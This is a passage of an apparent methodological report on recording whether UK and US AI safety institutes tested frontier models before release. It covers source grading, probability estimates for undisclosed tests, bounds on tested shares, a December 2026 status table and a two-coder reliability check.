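| Release on 1 September 2026 | UK status | UK grade | US status | US grade |
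|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (limited) | Access not given | B | Ambiguous | C |
| Fable 5.1 (general) | No statement | None | Ambiguous | C |

From 1 September the institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer. By testing it that way, the institute would have learned mostly about Anthropic's safeguards and much less about what the model can do without them. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on an older version of Firefox. Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

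### British access after September

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, describes the change as permission for American developers to give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher, describing the same report, writes that UK AISI has regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

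The difference matters because a company that has permission to share a model may still not share it. Reuters' version is safer to use. It is also odd that Butcher's version includes Google DeepMind, since the accounts of Politico's story name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. The request may have been broader than Politico knew, or Butcher's list may just cover the companies that normally work with UK AISI. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reversal rests on the Telegraph's reporting.

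UK AISI's 1 December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is firmer evidence that OpenAI, at least, was cooperating, because AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer presumably could not have done. But the report gives no date of access, so the test may have come after release.

Neither October account says that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 or planned to. The British entry, last checked in December 2026, therefore remains "access not given".

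### Rules for grading press and company statements

1. Trace each report to its origin. The source for the October reversal is the Telegraph, even if the researcher read about it in The Straits Times, which carried Reuters, which cited the Telegraph. If the original isn't available, compare several retellings and use only what they agree on.

2. Count repeats once. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and ABC News both carried the same Associated Press story about the American testing centre, so the two pages are one source. Bloomberg's British official does count separately from Politico's sources, because Bloomberg spoke to a different person. Commentary doesn't count at all. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion of UK AISI a "worrying precedent", but he was reacting to the Financial Times report and wasn't offering new evidence about access.

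3. Grade each claim separately. One article can contain a well-sourced fact about access, a mistaken claim about precedent and a guess about motives.

4. Separate "not shared" from "not shared yet". The White House reportedly asked companies to wait for an American review, and Anthropic said it was trying to widen access, so neither ruled out sharing the model with the British later. If UK AISI eventually receives Mythos 5.1, its status should change to "access only after release". Nothing that happens later can change it to "tested before release".

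5. Date every statement, and separately date the event it describes. On 9 September Jones wrote that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "last week". OpenAI released Astra that week, on 3 September, and the institute tested it at some earlier time that nobody has published. Copying "last week" into the record as the test date would turn a loose phrase into a false fact.

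## Interpreting a release with no statement

For many releases, nobody has publicly said whether a government tested the model. The record lists these as "no statement". The likelihood that a government tested one of these models depends on how often it tests such models and how often anyone announces those tests.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that Google's reply did not address the question. Google had first sent that reply on 2 April. It mentioned only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" and promised more documents. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini, so readers had some reason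 to expect that the answer was yes.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It doesn't mention outside testing. It does refer to evaluators who "sit outside of the model development team", but this most naturally means other Google staff. The card says a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available.

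The card also left out much about Google's own safety tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who suggested that Google might not have finished testing, or might have finished and decided to hold the results back until the full release. The card would look the same in either case, and its omission of government testers is ambiguous in the same way.

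According to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google amended the card on 28 April to mention "third party external testers". Google updated the card again on 9 May. That version mentions the testers in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which reports only Google's internal results. Google writes in the present tense that it "performs" evaluations through outside testers. This could describe its usual practice, so it doesn't establish that anyone outside Google had the model before 25 March.

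The May version also names the UK AI Safety Institute in a footnote about Inspect, the institute's public testing software, which can run some of Google's hacking challenges. A text search would find the name, but the footnote isn't evidence of a government test.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in early summer. It describes outside groups that had "a number of weeks" with a version called Preview 05-06. These groups "included civil society and commercial organizations", which doesn't rule out a government, but the report doesn't mention one. In any case, tests of a May version can't show that anyone tested the March release beforehand.

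The British government also didn't say whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro when a member of Parliament asked in July how well Google had kept its safety commitments with the model. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *Google* that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers.

The answer came at the end of August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise. Whether Google broke it is a separate question from what status the model should have. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's statement to Fortune that its models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement doesn't give a date, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on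 25 March.

Google's statement to Fortune is compatible with what it told TIME, but is easy to misread because it begins "As part of our development process", which sounds like testing before release. Google may have meant the finished version it released in June, since it regarded the March version as experimental, but it didn't explain.

### The right status at each date

| Date in 2025 | What became public | UK status | US status |
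|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without a card | No statement | No statement |
| 9 April | Google has not answered Fortune's question about either institute | No statement | No statement |
| 16 April | Card with no mention of outside testing | No statement | No statement |
| 28 April | Amended card with unnamed outside testers | No statement | No statement |
| Early summer | Technical report on outside tests of a May version | No statement | No statement |
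| 7 July | A minister's answer that doesn't address testing | No statement | No statement |
| Late August | Google tells TIME that UK AISI got the model after release | Access only after release | No statement |

The British entry should have stayed the same for about five months, because none of the several documents published in that time reported any contact between Google and a government over this model. If Google had made only its August statement to Fortune, the entry would have become "ambiguous", because that statement names UK AISI but leaves the timing unclear.

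The final British entry gets a B. TIME doesn't name Google's spokesperson, but the spokesperson spoke on the record for the company, so the source isn't anonymous. Fortune had asked about both institutes, but Google eventually answered only about the British one, so the American entry never changed.

The unanswered question belongs in the notes, with its date. It is slightly stronger evidence than ordinary silence that UK AISI had no early access, because a company that had given it access could have ended an embarrassing story by saying so. But press officers often send a prepared statement whatever they are asked, and a company may have agreed to keep a test confidential.

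Preview 05-06 and the June version need their own rows if their weights differ from those of the March release. The card gives different benchmark scores for the March and May versions, which suggests that the weights differ. Google told TIME that UK AISI got access after 25 March, but did not say how long after. It could have been in April, before either of the later versions came out, or in July, after both. The UK testing status of both later versions is therefore "ambiguous".

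### Estimating the chance of an undisclosed test

The status "no statement" doesn't tell readers how likely a test was, but a simple formula can. It needs two inputs:

- **p** is the share of releases that the government tests before release.
- **d** is the disclosure rate, the share of those tested models for which somebody says so publicly.

Suppose at first that developers never announce the absence of a test. The silent releases then consist of those that the government tested without anyone saying so, which make up p(1 − d) of all releases, and those it didn't test, which make up 1 − p. The chance that the government tested a silent release is the first group's share of the total:

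**p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

For example, if p is 0.7, the government tests 70 of every 100 releases. If d is 0.8, the public learns about 56 of those tests, and the other 14 tested releases have no statement. The 30 untested releases have no statement either. The government therefore tested 14 of the 44 releases with no statement, or 32%.

The table gives the result for other values.

| Share tested (p) | d = 0.95 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.4 |
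|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 17% | 38% |
| **0.7** | **10%** | **32%** | **58%** |
| 0.9 | 31% | 64% | 84% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody outside the governments and companies knows p or d for either country.

With p at 0.7, the probability that a silent release was tested ranges from 10% to 58%, depending on the disclosure rate d. Silence makes a test less likely unless d is zero, but at this p a silent release is still more likely than not to have been tested if d is below about 0.57. People who treat every silent release as untested are in effect assuming that d is close to 1.

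The share of models tested, p, matters as much as the disclosure rate. At a disclosure rate of 0.8, the probability that a model released with no statement was tested is 17% if p is 0.5 and 64% if p is 0.9. Two people who agree on a developer's disclosure rate can therefore draw opposite conclusions from its silence if they assume different values of p.

The assumption that nobody announces the absence of a test is only roughly true. Google disclosed that UK AISI had no early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only after five months and a public accusation. Let *a* be the share of untested releases for which somebody discloses the absence. These releases are no longer silent, so 1 − p in the formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − a). With p at 0.7, d at 0.8 and *a* at 0.3, the chance that the government tested a silent release rises from 32% to 40%. The more often journalists and officials expose missing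 tests, the more likely it is that a release that remains silent was tested.

The status column should not include these percentages. A release with no statement is listed as "no statement" whether the estimated chance of a test is 10% or 84%. The estimate can go in the notes with the values of p and d used to calculate it, so that readers who disagree with those values can substitute their own.

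### Why disclosure rates differ

One disclosure rate for all releases would be misleading.

OpenAI has named UK AISI in several recent cards, while Google and xAI have tended to mention only unnamed outside testers. A Google or xAI card might well look the same whether or not a government had tested the model.

A government can disclose a test even when the developer doesn't, so the strength of silence as evidence varies by country. UK AISI still publishes findings on named models, but CAISI has stopped. American tests are therefore probably less likely to be disclosed, and silence about them is weaker evidence that they didn't happen.

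Both p and d also vary over time. The two institutes published joint reports on named models in late 2024, so d for the American institute was probably higher then than in late 2026. The share tested, p, can also change quickly. Kelly reported in September 2026 that UK AISI would not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the White House request behind that story had any effect, p for Britain fell for a while, and an estimate based on the previous year's testing would have been too high.

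The **type of model** mainly affects p. Google says in its technical report that its external testing programme concentrates on the most capable Gemini models and had not tested the smaller Flash models at all. The programme covers outside groups in general, but a government institute with limited staff would probably make similar choices. When a release has no statement, an undisclosed test is therefore less likely for a small model than for a flagship.

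The disclosure rate also rises with time. Some tests become public in the system card on launch day, and others weeks later. The institutes' findings on GPT-6 Astra and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about four weeks after release. If the developer of either model had left the institutes out of its card, the model would have looked untested for most of a month. Silence on the first day is therefore much weaker evidence that a model was untested than silence after six months, and an estimate should use the disclosure rate for the time since release.

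A reader can roughly estimate a developer's part of the disclosure rate by counting how many of the developer's models that an institute says it tested before release have cards that mention the institute. If the institute names ten models and eight of their cards mention it, the developer's rate is about 80%. This estimate will usually be too high, because institutes and developers often agree on what to publish, so if one side wants to keep a test quiet, it's likely that neither will mention it. Most developers also have too few named models for this method.

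### When a developer stops naming testers

A developer's silence is stronger evidence that no government tested a model if the developer usually names its government testers. If we put the chance of a test at 70% before accounting for the silence, the estimated chance falls to 10% for a developer that discloses 95% of its tests and to 58% for one that discloses 40%.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, share a system card with GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI named UK AISI only for its tests of Astra. If UK AISI had tested Sol or Luna before release, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it, so a test is fairly unlikely, although the status of both models is still "no statement".

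A weakness of this reasoning is that a developer that stops mentioning government testing may have stopped giving the government its models (a fall in p) or may only have stopped disclosing the tests (a fall in d). Both produce the same card, but their implications are very different. A new confidentiality agreement or a government's decision to stop publishing would be a reason to suspect the second. Continued detailed naming of private testers is some evidence for the first, but governments may insist on confidentiality where private testers don't.

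A developer's history of giving models to a government can mislead in the other direction. In April 2025 an outsider who knew that UK AISI had tested earlier Gemini models, and that Google said little about its testers, might have set p at 0.9 and d at 0.4. The formula gives an 84% chance of a British test before release, but the institute didn't have the model. An estimate of 84% should be wrong about one time in six, so one miss doesn't refute it, but the miss does show why the estimate can't replace a statement.

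### One card and two governments

The lack of a statement can mean different things for different countries. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the record lists "access not given" for Britain and "ambiguous" for the United States, where some organisations reportedly had early access to the model.

Besides METR and the cyber testers, Anthropic names several private organisations in the card, including Frontier Design Group, which helped with a biology exercise, and Dyno Therapeutics, which worked on two biological tests. The pages on outside tests of AI research and cyber safeguards don't mention a government.

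Someone who read those pages on launch day could have used the formula once for each country:

| | Share tested (p) | Disclosure rate (d) | Chance of a test behind the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.9 | 0.9 | 47% |
| United States | 0.9 | 0.3 | 86% |

The British disclosure rate is high because Anthropic had named UK AISI in the card for the previous Mythos model, and the institute publishes its own findings. The American rate is low because CAISI had probably stopped publishing. The result is in the right direction for both countries, but that is weak support for the method. The inputs are also illustrative, and it is easy to choose inputs that fit an outcome already known.

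The absence of an American tester from Anthropic's card doesn't rule out an American test. Anthropic says the card describes the contributions of its external testers, but it is referring to testers it thanks for "sharing their results with us". The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, and an agency that kept its results to itself wouldn't be among those testers.

Even a named tester can leave things out. In a footnote to its account in the card, METR says it used one more source of information, which it was "not able to disclose at this time". Readers of that footnote know that something is missing, but they get no such warning when a card omits a government test.

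### Putting bounds on the share tested

The formula needs guesses about p and d. For many releases together, we can find a range for the share tested without either guess, by counting every silent release first as untested and then as tested. The true share must lie between the two results.

Suppose a record has 20 releases, with 11 confirmed as tested before release, 2 confirmed as not tested and 7 silent. (These numbers are also made up.)

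- **Lower bound:** the government tested none of the 7. The share tested is 11 out of 20, or 55%.
- **Upper bound:** it tested all 7. The share is 18 out of 20, or 90%.

The tested share is between 55% and 90%. People often give a single number instead, but that requires an assumption about the releases with no statement. Dividing 11 by 20 treats silence as proof that no test took place. Dividing 11 by 13, which gives 85%, leaves out the releases with no statement and so assumes that the government tested them as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because it is easier to find out that a test took place than that none did.

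The statuses fit into the calculation as follows:

| Status | In the lower bound | In the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | Tested | Tested |
| Access only after release | Not tested | Not tested |
| Access not given | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ambiguous | Not tested | Tested |
| No statement | Not tested | Tested |
| Exempt | Left out | Left out |

Each government needs its own bounds, and so does each kind of release, limited or general.

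The bounds also limit the disclosure rate, d. The government tested at most 18 of the 20 models, and the public knows about 11 of those tests, so d must be at least 11/18, or 61%. A rate of 0.4 is impossible for this set of releases because it would imply more than 27 tested models. If d were 0.8, the government would have tested about 14 of the 20, including about 3 of the 7 silent releases, but public sources don't identify which 3.

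The gap of 35 percentage points shrinks only when somebody states whether a model was tested. Unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, it won't shrink as more releases are added if the new ones lack statements just as often. One newly confirmed test would raise the lower bound to 60%, and one new confirmation that a test didn't happen, such as Google's disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Pro, would reduce the upper bound to 85%.

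The bounds are only as reliable as the confirmed entries. If 2 of the 11 confirmed tests rest on press reports graded C or D, it is worth calculating stricter bounds that treat those 2 as unknown. The lower bound then drops to 9 out of 20, or 45%, and the upper bound stays at 90%. If the 2 confirmed absences also rest on press reports alone, treating them as unknown raises the upper bound to 100%.

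Bounds are especially useful for comparing developers. Suppose one company has five releases, all confirmed as tested, and another has five releases, one confirmed as tested and four with no statement. The share of releases tested is 100% for the first company and between 20% and 100% for the second. The record supports the claim that the second company's tests are less well documented, but not that the government tested fewer of its models.

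## Assembling a record for 2024 to 2026 and checking it against existing scorecards

The record covers 22 major releases or release families, from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. The list of models was compiled before the search for evidence began. Five of the 22 had both a limited and a general release and have a row for each, so the record has 27 rows, 21 for general releases and 6 for limited ones.

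This first edition of the record has large gaps. For 21 of its 54 cells, the document most likely to settle the status, usually a system card, has not yet been searched. Those cells read "not yet searched" because marking them "no statement" could wrongly fault the developer for not disclosing the information.

Three rows draw on the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. One of the index's indicators covers outside testing before deployment.

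### The record in December 2026

"Tested" means "tested before release", and the letter is the source grade. For rows that still need a search, the last column lists where to start.

| General release | Date | UK | US | Deciding source, or where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 Oct 2024 | Tested (A) | Tested (A) | Institutes' joint report; Anthropic's model card |
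| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | Tested (A) | Tested (A) | Institutes' joint report; OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | OpenAI's launch-day card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Access only after release (B) | No statement | Google's statement to TIME |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | No statement | No statement | Future of Life Institute |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | OpenAI's launch-day card |
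| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Ambiguous (B) | Ambiguous (B) | Anthropic's post on its work with both institutes |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | No statement | No statement | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Tested (B) | Tested (B) | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Google's launch announcement |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 Apr 2026 | No statement | No statement | xAI's system card |
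| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | Tested (A) | Tested (B) | OpenAI's system card; AISI's evaluation |
| Fable 5 | By 12 Jun 2026 | Ambiguous (B) | Not yet searched | First version of Anthropic's card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | Tested (B) | Ambiguous (B) | OpenAI's July card |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not yet checked | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Anthropic's card |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | No statement | Ambiguous (C) | Anthropic's card; Financial Times |
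| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | Tested (A) | No statement | OpenAI's card; AISI's September post |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Anthropic's card |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 Oct 2026 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Google's launch documents |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Anthropic's card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By Nov 2026 | Ambiguous (B) | Not yet searched | AISI's December report; OpenAI's card |

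| Limited release | Date | UK | US | Deciding source, or where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | Tested (B) | Ambiguous (B) | AISI's May post; Anthropic's card |
| Mythos 5 | By 12 Jun 2026 | Ambiguous (B) | Not yet searched | First version of Anthropic's card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 Jun 2026 | Ambiguous (B) | Ambiguous (B) | OpenAI's June and July cards |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | Access not given (B) | Ambiguous (C) | UK AISI's director; Financial Times |
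| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 Sep 2026 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Google's safety report |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | Not yet searched | Not yet searched | Anthropic's card |

For Claude Opus 5.5, press coverage alone supports "no statement" in the British column, but the system card still needs a search.

The British column has four A grades and the American column has two, both from 2024. Neither government's publications help much for 2025. No title or summary in AISI's index of its posts names a newly tested frontier model between the o1 report of December 2024 and a post of 26 November 2025 about three Claude models. Eight of the 22 listed models came out in that gap, so their rows depend mostly on what developers chose to disclose.

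Slightly more of CAISI's work is public than press accounts suggest. AISI's index includes a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It appeared in July 2026, the month after the White House reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, so it is worth searching British publications for American tests too.

### Totals and interim bounds

For the bounds, "not yet searched" counts as unsettled, like "ambiguous" and "no statement".

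| | Rows | Tested | Known not tested before release | Ambiguous or no statement | Not yet searched | Tested share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, general | 21 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 29% to 95% |
| US, general | 21 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 19% to 100% |
| UK, limited | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 17% to 83% |
| US, limited | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% to 100% |

These ranges are correct but too wide to be of much use or to quote as findings about the governments. Half of the uncertainty about the British general releases comes from seven unfinished searches. If each one turned up a confirmed test, the lower bound would rise from 29% to 62%. If none did, the range would stay the same, but it would then measure how much developers and governments have not disclosed.

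Leaving out the seven rows would narrow the British range to between 43% and 93%, but it would favour releases whose tests were easy to find.

None of the confirmed tests rests on a press report, so stricter bounds that ignore grades C and D would be the same.

The totals by developer cover general releases only:

| Developer | Rows | UK: confirmed tests | UK: tested share | US: confirmed tests | US: tested share |
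|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 5 | 63% to 100% | 3 | 38% to 100% |
| Anthropic | 7 | 1 | 14% to 100% | 1 | 14% to 100% |
| Google | 3 | 0 | 0% to 67% | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | 0% to 100% | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 0% to 100% | 0 | 0% to 100% |

OpenAI accounts for five of the six confirmed British tests, but its lead over Anthropic partly reflects which models are on the list rather than how much each company cooperates with the British. The post of 26 November 2025 covers AISI's alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "a pre‑release snapshot of Opus 4.5". According to the Future of Life Institute, UK AISI also had an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 from 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. Adding Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are not on the list, would raise Anthropic's British lower bound from one in seven to three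 in nine.

But adding only those two because someone confirmed the tests would be cheating. A second edition could instead include every company's flagship and higher-risk models.

### Rows that were hard to code

**GPT-5.** A law firm's summary of OpenAI's account does not specify the timing of UK AISI's tests or link CAISI to this model. The Future of Life Institute's indicator lists both CAISI and UK AISI among GPT-5's outside testers. Both tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. CAISI also tested the safeguards, and UK AISI tried to break through them. Outside assessors received early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates.

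An entry in someone else's scorecard is hard to grade because the grades are defined for statements from a developer, a government or a reporter. Here the institute appears to be relaying what OpenAI published or told it, so both cells get a B. Once somebody has checked OpenAI's launch-day card, it should replace the scorecard as the deciding source. GPT-5 also raises the number of publicly known models that had an American evaluation before May 2026 from seven to eight.

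AISI's first account of its tests of Mythos Preview supported only a status of "ambiguous". The following month, in a post on how fast cyber capabilities are advancing, AISI called that work "our pre-deployment testing of Mythos Preview". The limited release counts as deployment here because it was the only one this model had, and because the rows for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet depend on the same word, although "deployment" could also mean a general release, which never came. The British status is now "tested before release". It gets a B because Anthropic has acknowledged only unnamed "government organizations", and the American status doesn't change for the same reason.

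**Fable 5 and Mythos 5.** The status is probably "tested before release", because Simula found UK AISI's results in Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic introduces the card's contents as "pre-deployment" evaluations. However, that introduction covers the whole card and doesn't date each test, and Anthropic has corrected the card at least once since publishing it. If UK AISI's results are in the launch-day version, both British cells should change. Anyone who saved a copy of that version could check in a few minutes.

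**GPT-6.2 Astra.** UK AISI undoubtedly tested this model, but the test date is missing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had been public since July and GPT-6 Astra since September, so AISI could easily have run this comparison after all three were out.

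AISI added that it expects to test other companies' models on the network in future, so the absence of Anthropic and Google from these results is not evidence about whether the institute had access to their models.

Google released at least two models under the name Gemini 4, which was first listed here as one entry. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later, and *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it the flagship. Unless Google states that the two models share weights, a test of Argon can't count as a test of Carbon.

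Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section titled "Independent External Safety Testing" (page 19) and sections with the same title under chemical and biological risks (page 30), cybersecurity (page 38) and harmful manipulation (page 52). It also has a section titled "Working with Other Third Parties", which starts on page 20. A government institute could plausibly appear under either title, so a coder needs to read the sections under both.

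Carbon may take more searching. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated index, has no entry for Carbon between Argon's of 13 October 2026 and the next one, of 5 November. Google may have put the information in another document, or may not have published a card for Carbon by then.

**Gemini 3 Pro.** The AI newsletter thezvi complained at the time that Google had not named Gemini 3's outside testers. A few weeks later, on 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode in a post about its expanded partnership with UK AISI, which a reader of the safety documents could easily have missed. Google called the three "other external experts", so it apparently considers UK AISI an external expert too, but that wording doesn't confirm that UK AISI tested Gemini 3. The next place to look for confirmation is the launch announcement.

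### Where the Future of Life Institute's index agrees and disagrees

The Future of Life Institute's indicator starts from the rules on outside testing in the EU's code of practice, under which developers should give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. For one model from each of eight companies, the institute lists who the testers were, what they tested, what access they had, and whether they can publish freely.

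The institute uses public documents and its own survey of the companies. The survey includes self-reported answers that appear nowhere else, such as how long testers had access to a model. These access times are given as ranges, such as more than two weeks but no more than three for OpenAI. They describe the longest access that any outside tester had, so they can't fill in the "days of access" field for a government.

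The November 2025 version overlaps with the record on four models:

| Model | The index | The record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CAISI, UK AISI and seven other testers | Tested by both governments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed civil society and commercial groups, for up to five weeks | UK had access only after release; no statement for the US |
| Grok 4 | Unnamed testers, for more than five weeks | No statement for either |
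| Llama 4 | "Not Mentioned" | No statement for either |

The GPT-5 rows agree because one comes from the other, so the agreement is not a check on either.

The two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro can both be right. They disagree because the index accepts any outside tester and describes tests of the later Preview 05-06, not of the March release.

Grok 4 scores well in the index on access and duration. By xAI's account, testers had a version without the usual safeguards, and had it for longer than testers at OpenAI or Google. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also cites third-party testing as evidence that the model was less able than a human professional to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. But xAI did not name the testers to the institute, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this. A company could score well on both measures without giving a model to a government.

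The index includes information that the record leaves out, such as whether outside testing finished before a model was in broad use inside the company. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-5 finished after that point, while xAI said its own was complete before it. This timing matters more than the public release date to anyone worried about what a model might do inside the developer's own systems.

The index also includes a government tester from a third country. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had worked on evaluations of "general safety issues" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under the industry ministry. The record has no column for China, so it would omit these evaluations even if it listed Z.ai's models.

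Outside evaluators test OpenAI's models before deployment under a nondisclosure agreement, so they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from that period. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards. The institute describes this as the arrangement for outside evaluators generally, and governments may have better terms. If they don't, an A grade for an OpenAI model should carry less weight, because matching statements from the developer and the tester could be one agreed text published twice.

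The November 2025 version can't be used to check most of the record, because 18 of the 27 rows are for models newer than any it covers. It would help to look for a later edition before comparing the two.

### Other trackers and scorecards

The other scorecards mostly measure something else, and people sometimes cite them as if they measured testing.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety policies of 12 companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. The companies published these policies after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, so the study also tracks the Seoul commitments, or at least the one to publish such a policy. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was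 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

Anthropic can rank first with only one confirmed British test in the record because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise. They list the possible gap between documented commitments and actual practice among their study's limitations. They also scored whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can promise outside testing in general without committing to give any particular model to a government, and one that promises little may still hand over every model it makes.

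AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, rates companies on a wide range of safety practices. Stelling and colleagues group it with the Future of Life Institute's index as a comprehensive evaluation that goes well beyond safety policies. An overall company rating can't confirm or contradict a row because it doesn't apply to a specific release. If a scorecard mentions a government test when explaining its rating, that explanation is worth tracing to its source.

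The AI Agent Index, an academic database hosted at MIT, comes closer because it has a field for third-party testing. Each entry covers an agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and several agents can run on the same model. For the Gemini app, it quotes Google's statement that "external raters" take part in red teaming, and notes that Google doesn't name them. These raters could be hired contractors, so the record would list this entry as "no statement". The database links to archived copies of its sources as well as the live pages, which would be a good practice for other trackers too.

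AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sometimes shows whether the institute tested a model, but it doesn't show when. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute didn't exist until 2023, so it must have tested the oldest of them after release.

None of these trackers combines one row per release, one column per government and a rule about dates, as the record does. Their totals shouldn't be compared as though they were estimates of the same quantity. The trackers are more useful for finding documents that the record's own search missed, as happened with GPT-5.

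### A check by two coders

Some entries in the record depend on judgement, such as whether "pre-deployment" settles the date for Mythos Preview. To find out how much, two people should code the same releases independently. The second coder should have had no part in writing the rules and should not have seen the finished table.

The coding is worth doing in two rounds. In the first, each coder gets only the list of releases and the written rules, and searches alone. In the second, the coders pool every document they found and code the rows again, still separately. If a disagreement disappears in the second round, one of them had missed a document, and the list of places to search needs to be longer. If it remains, either the rules are unclear or the evidence can support two readings. An unclear rule has to be rewritten and applied again to every row, including the ones on which the coders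 agreed.

The share of cells on which they agree will look better than it should, because two people who fill in "no statement" a lot will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the share of cells on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder assigns each status. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

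Suppose two coders agree on 42 of 50 cells, so pₒ is 0.84. Suppose also that each of them uses "no statement" for 40% of cells, "tested" for 30%, "ambiguous" for 20% and "access not given" for 10%. The chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30. Kappa is then 0.54 / 0.70, or about 0.77. (These numbers are made up.)

The first edition has only 33 searched cells, so a few disagreements would change kappa substantially. The coders should publish the full list of disagreements alongside kappa, because a split between "tested" and "ambiguous" changes the lower bound, while one between "ambiguous" and "no statement" leaves both bounds unchanged.

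Where the two coders can't agree, a third person should decide, and the record should keep both original codes. It also takes little effort to black out the names of companies and models in the key passages for the second round. A coder who thinks well of Anthropic may read "government organizations" more generously in an Anthropic document than in one from xAI.

Two coders can still make the same mistake. If neither finds a system card's appendix, they will agree on the wrong status, and only someone outside the project who knows the correct one can fix it.

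### Publishing the evidence and the corrections

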